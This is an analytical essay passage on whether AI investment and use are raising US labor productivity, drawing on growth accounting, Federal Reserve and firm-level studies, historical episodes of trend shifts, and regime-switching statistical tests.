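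CSIS objects that capital has also been growing more slowly than before the pandemic, which is odd if firms are investing heavily in tools that save labor. But capital deepening can still increase when capital grows more slowly, because it depends on capital per hour. Suppose growth in capital slows from 3.0% to 2.7% a year while growth in hours slows from 1.7% to 0.4%. Capital per hour then grows 2.3% a year instead of 1.3%, which adds about 0.4 points to labor productivity growth. Part of the capital deepening may therefore again come from the slowdown in hours.

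Growth accounting also counts capital according to its cost, whether or not anybody uses it. A new data center adds to capital deepening on the day it opens. If half its servers sit idle, they don't produce the output that the calculation assumes, and measured TFP falls. A year of heavy AI investment and weak TFP could therefore mean that companies are building well ahead of demand or that the investment is a mistake.

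### Data centers as demand

Brynjolfsson has claimed an AI productivity take-off, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* objects that GDP might be growing because companies are spending so much on AI infrastructure. (The article also points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI.) Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, puts spending on data centers and the computers and communications equipment that fill them at about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year.

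How much of this raises GDP depends on where the equipment comes from:

GDP = consumption + investment + government purchases + exports − imports

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on a data center, including $250 million on American construction and equipment and $750 million on servers from Taiwan. Investment rises by $1 billion, imports rise by $750 million, and GDP rises by $250 million. The servers are counted in investment even though they were made abroad, so subtracting imports cancels them out and they neither raise nor lower GDP.

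Estimates that skip the subtraction are several times larger than those that include it.

| Estimate | Period | Imports deducted? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furman, 2025 | First half of 2025 | No | About 92% of GDP growth |
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | No | 1.7 points of 2.0% growth |
| Tedeschi | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.4 points of 2.0% growth |
| Furman, 2026, buildout alone | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Yes | GDP 0.3% higher |
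| Furman, 2026, with the stock market boom | Mid-2024 to third quarter of 2026 | Yes | GDP 0.6% higher |

Reportify's *Most US Growth Now Rides on AI* quotes the 92% figure. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* gives Tedeschi's two numbers, which cover only spending on computers. It also quotes a prediction by David Sacks, President Trump's AI czar, that AI would add two points to growth in 2026. Counting the imported chips gives about the same figure.

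Furman's later estimate comes from FRB/US, the model that Federal Reserve staff use for forecasting. Furman took the rise in data center spending above its 2015–22 trend, which reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, and assumed that 75% of it went on imports. That leaves about 0.3% of GDP in direct spending. The model also accounts for the Fed raising interest rates in response to the extra demand, which holds back housing and other investment. Private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The stock market boom doubles the total effect because shareholders who feel richer spend more.

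Furman's figures come to between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points of GDP growth a year over a little more than two years. The Decoder's objection is therefore valid, but the effect it describes is small. Furman says the model may also underestimate imports, which would make the effect even smaller. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, uses a broader definition that includes software and power facilities. It finds a meaningful contribution to GDP growth from 2025 to early 2026, though the contribution varies a great deal from quarter to quarter, depending on when the imports arrive.

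The builders' hours rise along with their output, so none of this is AI making the economy more productive. The boom can still make productivity look higher for a while, because firms facing a surge in orders work their existing staff and machines harder. Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity benefits. Furman thinks a small one has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

### The Federal Reserve staff paper

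*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), the most careful official assessment, concludes that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors already at work before generative AI spread. Four Federal Reserve economists mostly completed the paper in June and published it in November.

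The authors expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity. They think it has the features of a general purpose technology because it is spreading widely, it is prompting related inventions such as coding assistants and new chips, and the core models keep improving. They also cite evidence that AI is already speeding up research.

They find AI's effect on the economy clearest in investment. Spending on data center buildings, and on the chips and other equipment inside them, has risen sharply, and they expect it to rise further as companies start projects already announced. AI use is also growing fast among consumers and firms, though most firms use it lightly or not at all. AI model developers have grown so quickly that they now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output.

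Carollo and colleagues also find that the boom has raised prices enough to push up headline inflation. Memory chips cost more because data centers need so many of them, and software prices have risen, perhaps partly because the software now includes AI features. These price increases can distort measured productivity. If a software company charges 10% more for a product that AI has made 10% better, real output has risen, but the data will not show the gain if statisticians record the 10% as inflation.

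Those who credit earlier factors argue that productivity growth rose before generative AI was in wide use, so AI cannot have started the pickup. The data support this, though AI may have contributed. Output per hour grew 2.0% in 2023 and 3.2% in 2024, leaving it about 2.2% higher than if it had grown 1.5% a year. The time workers reported saving with AI implied a total productivity gain of about 1.1% by late 2024. Even if all the time saved went into extra output, which is unlikely, AI would explain no more than half of the extra growth.

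However, the cause of the pickup may since have changed. Growth in 2025 was 2.3%, 0.8 points above the old rate, and the estimates from reported time savings imply that AI was by then adding between 0.2 and 0.6 points a year. An older cause may therefore have started the pickup and faded, while AI replaced part of its contribution. The argument from timing cannot rule this out, and the annual totals would look much the same either way.

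### Industries that use more AI

If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have risen most in the industries that use it most. In November 2025, Bick and colleagues found evidence of this pattern. They calculated that output per hour had grown 2.16% a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, against 1.43% from 2015 to 2019, and found that the extra growth was larger in industries where workers reported saving more time with generative AI. SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy* reports that industries with one percentage point more time saved had productivity growth 2.7 points further above their pre-pandemic trend. The correlation was 0.32, and the researchers stress that it does not prove causation.

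The effect is too large to come from AI alone. Saving 1% of working hours can raise output per hour by about 1%, if people use the saved time just as productively. A gain of 2.7 points implies that something besides AI is also raising productivity in the industries that use it heavily.

The correlation of 0.32 is also weak. Time savings account for only about a tenth of the variation between industries. The standard US classification divides the economy into 20 broad sectors, and with 20 data points, a correlation at least this strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. It would take nearly 40 industries to meet the usual standard of statistical significance, but splitting a survey of 5,000 or 6,000 people that many ways would make each industry's time savings very uncertain.

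Causation could also run the other way. An industry with booming sales has money for AI tools and staff with a reason to try them, and its output per hour rises even without AI because it uses its existing capacity more fully. Its workers may also give more optimistic estimates of the time they save. Measuring each industry against its own earlier trend, as the St. Louis Fed did, accounts for industries that have always grown faster, but not for those whose growth changed after 2019 for some other reason, such as labor hoarding or the move to remote work.

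CSIS found no relationship between AI exposure and productivity through 2024, and other studies have more mixed results. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* finds in its main model that AI raises productivity and reduces the use of inputs, but the result is less robust when the model uses different dates for the spread of AI. Soto and colleagues group industries by AI exposure and find faster productivity growth in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance, and professional and business services. But productivity in these industries was already growing faster, and the trends in all the groups have been fairly steady. They suggest watching for a widening gap between the groups.

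The Kansas City Fed's *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (2026) finds that the productivity pickup since 2022 is larger than the one before the pandemic but shared by fewer industries. Within professional services, the gains are concentrated in computer systems design and a miscellaneous category. Computer systems design is where one would first look for an effect of AI coding tools. But the industry also hired heavily during the pandemic and has since cut back, so we would also expect gains there if firms had been hoarding workers.

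### The information sector

The most striking industry figures are for the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecommunications and data processing. Output per worker there rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (October 2026).

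The information sector employs only 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 7% of GDP. The blog's scaling figures put its output per worker in early 2024 at about $585,000 in constant dollars, roughly four times the national figure of $143,000. The sector's productivity has grown 7.7% a year since 2010, and last year it grew 6 points faster than that, which added about 0.4 points to national growth. Output per worker in the whole economy grew about one point faster than its average since 2010, so on this rough calculation the information sector accounts for more than a third of the difference.

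That would be a large contribution if it came from people using AI, but much of it may come from companies that sell AI. The sector includes data centers, and a company that doubles its servers can sell about twice as much computing with hardly any extra staff. Capital deepening and demand for AI then raise output per worker, even if customers gain nothing from the computing they buy.

Productivity also rises when firms cut jobs without losing output. Fortune (2026) reported that Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics had noticed that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. Brown acknowledged that earlier cuts had probably corrected for over-hiring in the pandemic. But companies were still cutting jobs while business boomed, and he concluded that AI was making a large contribution to productivity growth.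 This is a better argument than the growth rate alone, because firms should eventually run out of surplus workers to cut. It would be stronger with figures that separated software publishers, whose staff use AI to write code, from the owners of data centers.

### Firms that spend more on AI

Studies of firms avoid the problem of having only 20 data points, but their results so far are mixed. *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found no link between AI and productivity across the whole economy, but gains of about 30% in two specific uses. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, surveyed executives at typical American firms, who reported larger productivity gains than those measured.

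*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) is the largest study with actual spending data. It matched Ramp's payment records to employment histories for 21,559 firms from January 2021 to February 2026. The analytics company Revelio Labs builds these histories from online professional profiles. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The study ranked adopters by their AI spending per employee in those first three months. The top third spent an average of $33.67 per employee a month and the rest $2.78, according to PYMNTS's *AI Adoption Fuels Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows*.

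Over the two years after adoption, the heavy spenders had 10.2% more staff and 12% more entry-level staff than the comparison firms. The light spenders showed no detectable change. The gains were concentrated in the information sector.

Selection is the main difficulty. Adopters were larger, more technical and faster-growing before they bought any AI, so comparing them with firms that never adopted would overstate AI's effect on growth. Kharazian and colleagues therefore compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later. This is much better, but it assumes that when a firm adopts AI is unrelated to its prospects. A startup that has just raised $20 million will probably buy AI tools and hire people in the same few months, and the funding would explain both.

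The way the study ranks firms could make this worse. It divides a firm's AI spending in the first three months by its number of employees in the month before adoption. If a firm grows from 10 to 20 people in those three months and buys subscriptions for all 20, the study still divides the bill by 10, which doubles the firm's measured spending per employee. Some firms may be in the heavy-spending group because they were growing fast.

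The study also measures jobs, not output per hour. A firm that hires 10% more people and sells 10% more has not become more productive. Its growth could still raise national productivity if its new workers came from less productive firms, or have no effect if it took customers from similarly productive ones.

### Separating AI from the rest

A convincing study would need some firms to get more AI than others for a reason unrelated to how well they are doing. The cleanest way is a lottery in which researchers recruit firms in many industries, pay for AI tools and training at a randomly chosen half, and offer the same to the rest two years later. They would measure output and hours from tax and payroll records, since executives and workers are poor judges of both. Random choice would make the two groups alike, on average, in how many surplus workers they had in 2021, how much they relied on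 immigrants, how much of their capacity they were using and how much software they already owned. The rival explanations therefore couldn't account for a productivity gap between the groups.

The study would have to be big, because the productivity of individual firms jumps around. Suppose yearly changes have a standard deviation of 25% and AI raises output per hour by 2%. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the number of firms needed in each group is

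2 × (2.8 × 25 ÷ 2)² = 2,450

That assumes every chosen firm uses the tools and no other firm does. More than half of Ramp's customers already pay for AI, so many firms in the comparison group would buy it themselves. If the lottery changed AI use at only 30% of firms, the average difference would shrink to 0.6% and each group would need about 27,000 firms. A study begun now would do better to vary the amount of AI each firm uses, for example by giving half of the firms a much larger budget for coding agents.

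A cheaper alternative is to compare firms whose office software contracts ended at different times. Many firms get AI features when they renew, and they often signed their previous multiyear contracts before chatbots existed. A firm whose contract ended in early 2024 got the features sooner than one whose contract ended in 2026, and neither chose the date with AI in mind. Ramp's records might identify the renewals, but researchers would still have to match them to data on output and hours.

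Either design would miss the effects on competitors. If an accounting firm with AI wins clients from one without it, the gap between the two overstates the gain to the economy. If the firm passes its savings on to clients through lower prices, the gap understates that gain. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to hold the lottery among local markets, giving the tools to every accounting firm in a chosen city, and compare output per hour between cities.

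## How past changes in growth were recognized

The trend of US productivity growth has shifted by a percentage point or more three times since the 1960s. Each time, most forecasters took at least four years to accept the shift.

| Turning point | Date now accepted | Yearly growth before and after | When forecasters changed their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 1973 | about 3%, then 1.5% | 1977 to 1979 |
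| Speed-up | End of 1995 | 1.5%, then nearly 3% | 1999 to 2000 |
| Slowdown | Late 2003 to early 2006 | nearly 3%, then 1.3% | A few in 2007, most after 2010 |

Even the accepted dates are approximate. Fernald (2014), in *Productivity and Potential Output Before, During, and After the Great Recession*, tested for breaks in data up to 2013. The speed-up dates to the second quarter of 1997 if output is measured by spending, but to the third quarter of 1995 if it is measured by income.

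### The slowdown of 1973

At the start of 1970 the president's Council of Economic Advisers expected productivity to grow 2.8% a year. It cut that estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, collected these estimates and found that a simple formula could reproduce much of the way forecasters learned:

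new estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

Each year the forecaster moves the estimate of trend productivity growth about a ninth of the way toward the newest figure. If the estimate is 1.5% and growth jumps to 2.5% and stays there, the estimate reaches 1.6% after one year, 2.0% after five and 2.2% after ten. The weight on new data is small because productivity growth normally varies from year to year by about as much as the trend shifted in 1973 or 1995.

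Applied to the figures available each January, the formula still gave 2.7% in 1974, so the Council's cut that year was probably not a response to the slowdown. The estimate fell to 1.7% by 1976, but the economy had just been through a deep recession, and productivity usually rebounds after one, so it was reasonable for forecasters to wait. The estimate did recover a little, to 2.0% in 1977, before falling to 1.4% in 1980. Economists did not agree that the trend had slowed until near the end of the decade.

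The early figures exaggerated the slowdown, so bad data did not cause this delay. The formula's estimate fell 1.2 points over the 1970s using the figures available at the time, but only 0.6 points using the figures as revised by 2004. Decades after the slowdown was recognized, the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity* still called it poorly understood.

### The Solow paradox

Growth stayed slow through the 1980s while companies bought computers. In July 1987 the MIT economist Robert Solow reviewed a book on American manufacturing for The New York Times. The book described a revolution in automation but argued that it did not need to show a break in productivity growth. In *We'd Better Watch Out*, Solow (1987) called this a cop-out, since productivity growth had slowed everywhere during the supposed revolution, even in Japan. "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity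 statistics," Solow wrote. The mismatch became known as the Solow paradox, and Brynjolfsson answered a version of the same complaint in February 2026.

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1999) reviews several explanations, one of which is that computers made up only a small share of the economy's capital. *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh, 2007) cites an estimate that computers contributed about 0.2 percentage points of the 2.3% yearly growth in output between 1980 and 1992. Another explanation is that the gains from computers were delayed. The economic historian Paul David had shown that factories took decades to reorganize around electric motors, and computers might need similar changes. In 1993 Paul Krugman considered this idea and rejected it, worrying that productivity growth might even decline.

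In 1987, Robert Solow remarked that computers could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He was right at the time, since productivity growth was slow even on revised figures, but it sped up in the mid-1990s. His observation was no guide to what computers would do in the next decade, and a lack of visible AI gains today is equally weak evidence about the 2030s.

### The speed-up of the 1990s

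In February 1997, more than a year after the speed-up began, BLS reported that productivity had grown 0.8% in 1996 and 0.7% a year over the previous decade. A month earlier, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had projected productivity growth of 1.15% a year for the next ten years. BLS then raised its figure for 1996 to 1.9% after a new survey lowered its estimate of hours worked and BEA raised its estimate of output. By 2007, the figure for 1996 was 2.7%. In January 2001, CBO was forecasting productivity growth of 2.7% a year.

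The table compares the formula's estimate with the long-run forecasts that three sources published early in each year. The last column of forecasts comes from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the Philadelphia Fed runs.

| Year | CBO | Council of Economic Advisers | Professional forecasters | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
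| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| 2004 | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Professional forecasters in the 1990s greatly underestimated the productivity growth that followed, but they would have done worse had they relied entirely on official figures. Kishor points out in *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*, a 2026 Econbrowser post, that their median ten-year forecast stayed at 1.5% from 1992 to 1998, while growth over the following decade came to between 2.1% and 2.7%. Still, 1.5% was twice the growth rate that BLS was publishing for the previous ten years.

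Part of the later jump in forecasts came from upward revisions to past growth. In 1999 BEA began counting software as investment, which raised measured growth both during the boom and in the years before it. The FRED Blog's *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026) shows that average growth for 1989 to 1995 was 0.89% in the data available in September 1996 and 1.40% in the data available in February 2000. That half-point revision is about a third of the size of the rise in CBO's forecast between 1997 and 2001. Many forecasters therefore learned that growth had sped up at the same time as they learned that earlier growth had been faster than they thought.

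Better data would have helped only a little. Even with the revised figures from the start, the estimate from Edge and colleagues' formula rises only 0.3 percentage points between 1995 and 2001, because accurate yearly figures are still noisy. Forecasters can learn faster by putting more weight on each new year, but then they overreact. With a weight of 0.219, estimated in another study, the formula's estimate rises from 0.8% in 1997 to 2.6% in 2001, falls to 2.2% in 2002 and reaches 3.2% in 2004.

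Some economists still doubted the speed-up after forecasts began to rise. Plosser (1999) wrote in September that the data were not yet strong evidence that the speed-up would last, because nearly all of it came from makers of durable goods, mainly computers. Fast growth continued for about five more years.

### Greenspan's inference in 1996

Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, concluded that productivity was speeding up even though the published figures were still weak. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) traces the argument through transcripts of the Fed's interest-rate meetings. Much of the evidence came from companies. In a 2004 speech quoted in *FOMC Learning and Productivity Growth*, Greenspan recalled that orders for high-tech equipment had picked up in 1993, when the economy was sluggish, which suggested that managers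 expected high returns from the new technology. Orders and profits kept rising through 1994 and 1995.

Profits and prices together can reveal productivity growth that the official figures miss. Suppose hourly pay rises 4% a year and prices rise 2%. If output per hour grows only 1%, the labor cost of each unit rises about 3%, faster than its price, and profit margins shrink. If margins are steady or rising, either output per hour is growing at least 2% or some other cost, such as imported parts, is falling. This method does not require a measure of total output, but it cannot distinguish faster productivity growth from a fall in other costs.

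Greenspan also asked two Fed economists, Carol Corrado and Larry Slifman, to break the official figures down by type of business. They found that, according to those figures, productivity in unincorporated service firms had fallen by about half a percent a year for two decades. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives retailers and legal practices as examples of services where a decline was implausible, because they faced competition and spent heavily on technology. In September 1996 the Fed's committee left its interest rate at 5.25%, although a substantial minority wanted to raise it.

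Later evidence supported the decision. The St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026) reports that productivity growth over the year to the third quarter of 1996 was first estimated at 0.4% and has since been revised to 2.5%. Unemployment fell to 4.7% by December 1997, while core inflation, which excludes food and energy, drifted down.

The industry study was weaker evidence than this success suggests. It showed that the statistics had understated service productivity for twenty years, not that productivity had just sped up. The American Prospect objected that if the official figures understated productivity growth, they also understated economic growth, so the error alone did not mean that the economy had more room to grow. Only the orders, profits and prices pointed to a recent change.

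Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chairman from 1994 to 1996, thought at the time that Greenspan was wrong. Thirty years later he told Fortune that Greenspan's success was "mostly skill", and compared it to Joe DiMaggio's record of getting a hit in 56 straight baseball games, which also took some luck (Roytburg, 2026, *The man who invented the Fed’s magic trick just died*).

The transcripts suggest that luck played a larger part in Greenspan's correct call than Blinder thinks. In December 1992, three years too early, Greenspan first suggested that trend productivity growth might have risen. According to figures published in 2004, productivity grew only 0.5% in 1993, 1.3% in 1994 and 0.6% in 1995. Fed staff also had good reason to doubt him. In August 1992, David Stockton, a senior Fed economist, had reminded the committee that many people in the early 1980s thought the trend had risen to 2% or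 more, and were disappointed. If productivity growth had not picked up after 1995, Greenspan might be remembered for making the same mistake.

Greenspan's reasoning was still good, and he was right to be cautious about it. He told the committee in December 1995 that it would not be sure for five to ten years. The decision to hold rates steady was also easy to reverse, and the Fed raised them by a quarter point in March 1997. It raised them again in June 1999, in the middle of the boom, as inflation began to climb (Furman 2026, *The real Greenspan lesson for Warsh on inflation*).

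### The slowdown of the mid-2000s

Forecasters were most optimistic just as the boom was ending. Kishor finds that their ten-year forecast reached 2.5% by 2004, but growth over the following decade was about 1.3%. In March 2004 Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, said the Fed had been "persistently surprised" by the strength of productivity, according to Wrightson ICAP's *Productivity*, a collection of officials' remarks. Two years later Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, still called underlying productivity growth strong.

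Jorgenson and colleagues calculate that productivity in the private economy grew faster in 2000–05 (3.1% a year) than in 1995–2000 (2.7%), even though spending on information technology had slumped. But hours worked, which had been growing about 2% a year, fell slightly after 2000, and this raised the amount of equipment per hour worked. Jorgenson and colleagues warned that this source of growth was likely to be temporary. In February 2007 they nevertheless projected productivity growth of 2.5% a year and saw little sign of a return to the slow growth of the 1970s and 1980s. That year Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told Congress that the recent slowdown in productivity growth was probably temporary but that the underlying pace might also have slowed somewhat, the NZ Herald reported.

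A regime-switching model that Kahn and Rich published in 2013 dates the slowdown in productivity growth to about 2004, but the data available at the time obscured it. Almost every revision after 2005 lowered the path of productivity, according to Fernald. Until the 2010 revision, output per hour seemed to have risen sharply and steadily through the recession that began at the end of 2007. In 2005, CBO estimated that the output nonfarm businesses could produce at full employment would grow 3.43% a year from 2000 to 2015. By 2015, it had lowered its estimate for the same years to 2.45%, according to CEPR, a Washington think tank.

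Ten years after the turning point, when the data problems had been resolved, economists still disagreed about how much of the slowdown had happened by 2007. In July 2014, Brad DeLong argued in Equitable Growth's *I Draw a Different Message from John Fernald's Calculations than He Does* that the slowdown before the financial crisis was small and that a much larger one came with the crisis.

In February 2023, in their first survey after ChatGPT's release, the professional forecasters lowered their ten-year forecast to 1.3%. By early 2026 they had raised it to 1.8%, still below the 2.2% a year that BLS reports for the period since 2019. Forecasters will have missed another change in growth in the same way if the recent pace lasts, but their caution will look justified if it fades.

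### What is different now

AI has spread faster than computers did. About one American worker in four used a computer in mid-1987 and one in two by the late 1990s, according to The New York Review of Books. Generative AI had almost no users at the end of 2022, and three years later about 41% of workers used it, according to a survey by Bick and colleagues. Faster adoption should make a given gain easier to see. If a technology raises output per hour by 5%, it adds half a percentage point a year to growth when the gain takes ten years and 1.25 points when it takes four. But many workers use AI only lightly, and firms may not reorganize any faster than they did around electric motors or computers.

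Private data have also improved. Greenspan had equipment orders, company profits and conversations with executives, and economists today have those plus monthly payment records and frequent surveys. Payment records, like equipment orders, track buying, which can rise years before any gain in output. The orders Greenspan cited picked up in 1993, at least two years before productivity did. Official figures still change a lot after publication.

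Greenspan's method may be harder to use this time because it relied on prices staying stable while pay and profits rose. According to Axios' *Why an AI productivity boom could justify higher rates* (2026), Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, argued in May 2026 that the right policy depends on whether a productivity surge is a surprise, as in 1995, or widely expected, as in 1999. People who expect a boom spend before it arrives, which pushes prices up. The AI buildout has already raised some prices, so productivity could be speeding up without the stable prices that Greenspan looked for.

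The biggest difference may be the size of the change. All three past shifts took so long to recognize mainly because they were only about one and a half percentage points, close to the normal variation from one year to the next. Growth of 10% a year would be far outside that variation in its first full year, so this history is a poor guide to it, though a good guide to an acceleration like the one Furman forecasts.

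The three episodes were all real changes in growth, so they show the harm in doubting a change but not the harm in believing in one too soon. The record should also include false alarms, such as the optimism of the early 1980s. Anyone who claims they would have recognized the 1995 speed-up within a year has to explain why the same kind of evidence would not have misled them in 1983.

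## Statistical tests for a change in trend

Economists are less likely to be misled by a few good quarters if they decide in advance how much evidence a new trend requires. For US productivity, the usual tool is a regime-switching model, in which growth moves between a low and a high average rate and each new figure changes the estimated probability of being in either one. James Hamilton introduced the method in the late 1980s. Kahn and Rich applied it to productivity in *Tracking the New Economy* (2003) and have maintained the model since. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?*, which they wrote with Alexander Cline in January 2025, put the probability that the United States was in a high-growth period at 41%.

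### One quarter at a time

In the January 2025 version, trend growth in output per hour is either 1.3% or 3.0% a year, and it rarely switches between the two. Economists can't observe the trend directly and must infer it from noisy quarterly figures. In the October 2003 revision of their paper, Kahn and Rich estimated that periods of high growth last 25 years on average and periods of low growth about 18. The chance of a switch in any one quarter is therefore about 1% when growth is high and 1.4% when it is low.

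Each quarter, the model first adjusts the old probability for the chance of a switch, then for the new growth figure:

new odds of high growth = old odds × (chance of this figure if the trend is 3.0% ÷ chance of it if the trend is 1.3%)

Suppose the probability of high growth is 45% before BLS reports growth of 3.6% for the third quarter of 2026. The odds of high growth, which are its probability divided by the probability of low growth, are then about 0.82. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, growth of 3.6% is 1.3 times as likely under a 3.0% trend as under a 1.3% trend. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives new odds of about 1.08, or a probability of 52%.

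The table runs this simple version, which uses productivity alone, over BLS's November figures. It starts from the Cleveland Fed's 41%.

| Quarter | Annualized growth | Probability of high growth, noise of 3 points | Probability of high growth, noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 41% | 41% |
| 2025, first | −0.1% | 32% | 21% |
| 2025, second | 4.2% | 41% | 41% |
| 2025, third | 4.5% | 53% | 65% |
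| 2025, fourth | 1.2% | 48% | 56% |
| 2026, first | 1.4% | 45% | 48% |
| 2026, second | 2.1% | 45% | 47% |
| 2026, third | 3.6% | 52% | 63% |

Quarterly growth above 2.15%, the midpoint between the two rates, raises the probability, and growth below 2.15% lowers it. Seven quarters of data moved the probability only from 41% to 52%, or to 63% if the noise is smaller. Revisions can also turn an increase in the probability into a decrease. BLS first put growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%, which would have raised the probability from 53% to 56%, but the revised figure of 1.2% lowers it to 48%.

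### How much evidence a quarter supplies

It is easier to add up evidence in log odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 10% is −2.2 in log odds and 90% is +2.2, so moving from one to the other takes 4.4. If growth really has risen, the average evidence from one quarter is:

evidence per quarter = (rise in trend growth)² ÷ (2 × noise²)

If trend growth rises from 1.3% to 3.0% and quarterly noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, each quarter of data adds an average of 1.7² ÷ (2 × 3²), or 0.16, to the log-odds that the rise has happened. Raising the probability of a rise from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 27 quarters, or nearly seven years. With noise of 2 points, it takes about 12 quarters. If growth jumped by 8 points, with noise of 3 points, each quarter would add 3.6, and one or two quarters would be enough.

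The wait depends on the square of the rise, so halving the size of an acceleration makes it four times as slow to detect.

| Rise in trend growth | Wait with noise of 3 points | Wait with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points, within most private forecasts for generative AI | about 500 years | about 220 years |
| 1 point, Furman's forecast | 20 years | 9 years |
| 1.7 points, the gap between the two regimes | 7 years | 3 years |
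| 8 points, roughly a 10% growth rate | 1 or 2 quarters | 1 quarter |

Economists could never confirm an effect of 0.2 percentage points on growth using quarterly productivity data, but an effect of 8 points would soon be obvious. Most of the argument about AI and growth concerns effects between those sizes, which take years to confirm or rule out.

These are averages, and actual results can differ a lot from them by luck. If growth really rose to 3.0%, the figures would still have a 29% chance of favoring the low rate after one year and a 7% chance after 27 quarters.

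The calculation also assumes that growth jumps on a known date between two known rates, that the data are final, and that the noise in one quarter is unrelated to the noise in the next. It ignores the chance of a switch, and including that chance would speed the climb at first and slow it near the top. Unknown dates and later revisions make the real wait longer.

Kahn and Rich found that the standard deviation of quarterly growth, a measure of its noise, was 4.2 points in 1948–73, 3.0 in 1974–95 and 2.5 from 1996 to 2002. With that much noise, detecting a 1.7-point rise would take about 53, 27 and 20 quarters, respectively. The seven quarters in the first table have a standard deviation of only 1.7 points, which would cut the wait to about nine quarters. But seven quarters are too few to measure noise well, and they are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from 1.1 to 3.8 points.

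A better reason to distrust the noise estimate of 1.7 points is that output per hour fell 1.5% in 2022. If quarterly noise were that small and independent, growth for a whole year would rarely be more than a point and a half from its trend. Business cycles push growth the same way for several quarters in a row, so the errors do not cancel as quickly as the formula assumes. Errors in the measured level of output cancel faster because they tend to reverse in the next quarter. A noise level of 2.5 to 3 points seems the most reasonable guess. At that level, an economist using productivity data alone would need five to seven years to detect a 1990s-sized acceleration.

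### Adding wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich try to detect a change in trend sooner by using more data. In standard growth theory, workers receive a steady share of income and households spend a steady share of it. Real pay per hour and real consumption per hour worked should then grow at the same long-run rate as output per hour. Each series contains the same trend plus some noise of its own, so faster growth in all three is better evidence of a change in trend than faster growth in one.

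If the three series had equal and independent noise, they would supply three times as much evidence as one series and cut a 27-quarter wait to nine. The gain is smaller because the series share some of their noise. All three are divided by the same estimate of hours, so if BLS underestimates hours, all three are overstated. The model also includes detrended hours worked to help separate the business cycle from the trend.

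With only productivity and hours, the estimated probability of high growth was still around 50% in mid-2002, more than six years after the 1990s speed-up. Adding pay and consumption raised it to 97%. Pay helped more over the whole postwar period, but consumption gave the stronger signal in the late 1990s.

Investors can react to good news at once, but when Kahn and Rich tried adding stock prices in *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (2006), they found them too volatile to help. The estimated probabilities jumped around more, even with hindsight.

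The method depends on labor's share of income staying roughly constant, but that share recently fell to 53.0%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Real hourly pay rose 1.0% over the year, while output per hour rose 2.1%. The pay figure is adjusted for consumer prices and the model uses the prices of business output, but a falling labor share means that pay lags productivity on the model's measure too. Weak pay growth lowers the estimated probability of a high trend, even if pay is weak only because owners of capital are keeping more of the gains.

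Pay data could seriously understate an acceleration caused by AI. In the scenarios with explosive growth, chips do work that people used to do, and labor's share of income could fall for years while output soared. Consumption data might overstate the acceleration, because a stock market boom can raise spending before productivity has risen.

### Real-time estimates and hindsight

For any past quarter, a regime-switching model can give a real-time estimate, which uses only the data up to that quarter, or a retrospective estimate, which also uses later data. Charts of the retrospective estimates make the model look very reliable, with high growth until 1973, low growth until the late 1990s, and few quarters in doubt, but people at the time did not have the later data.

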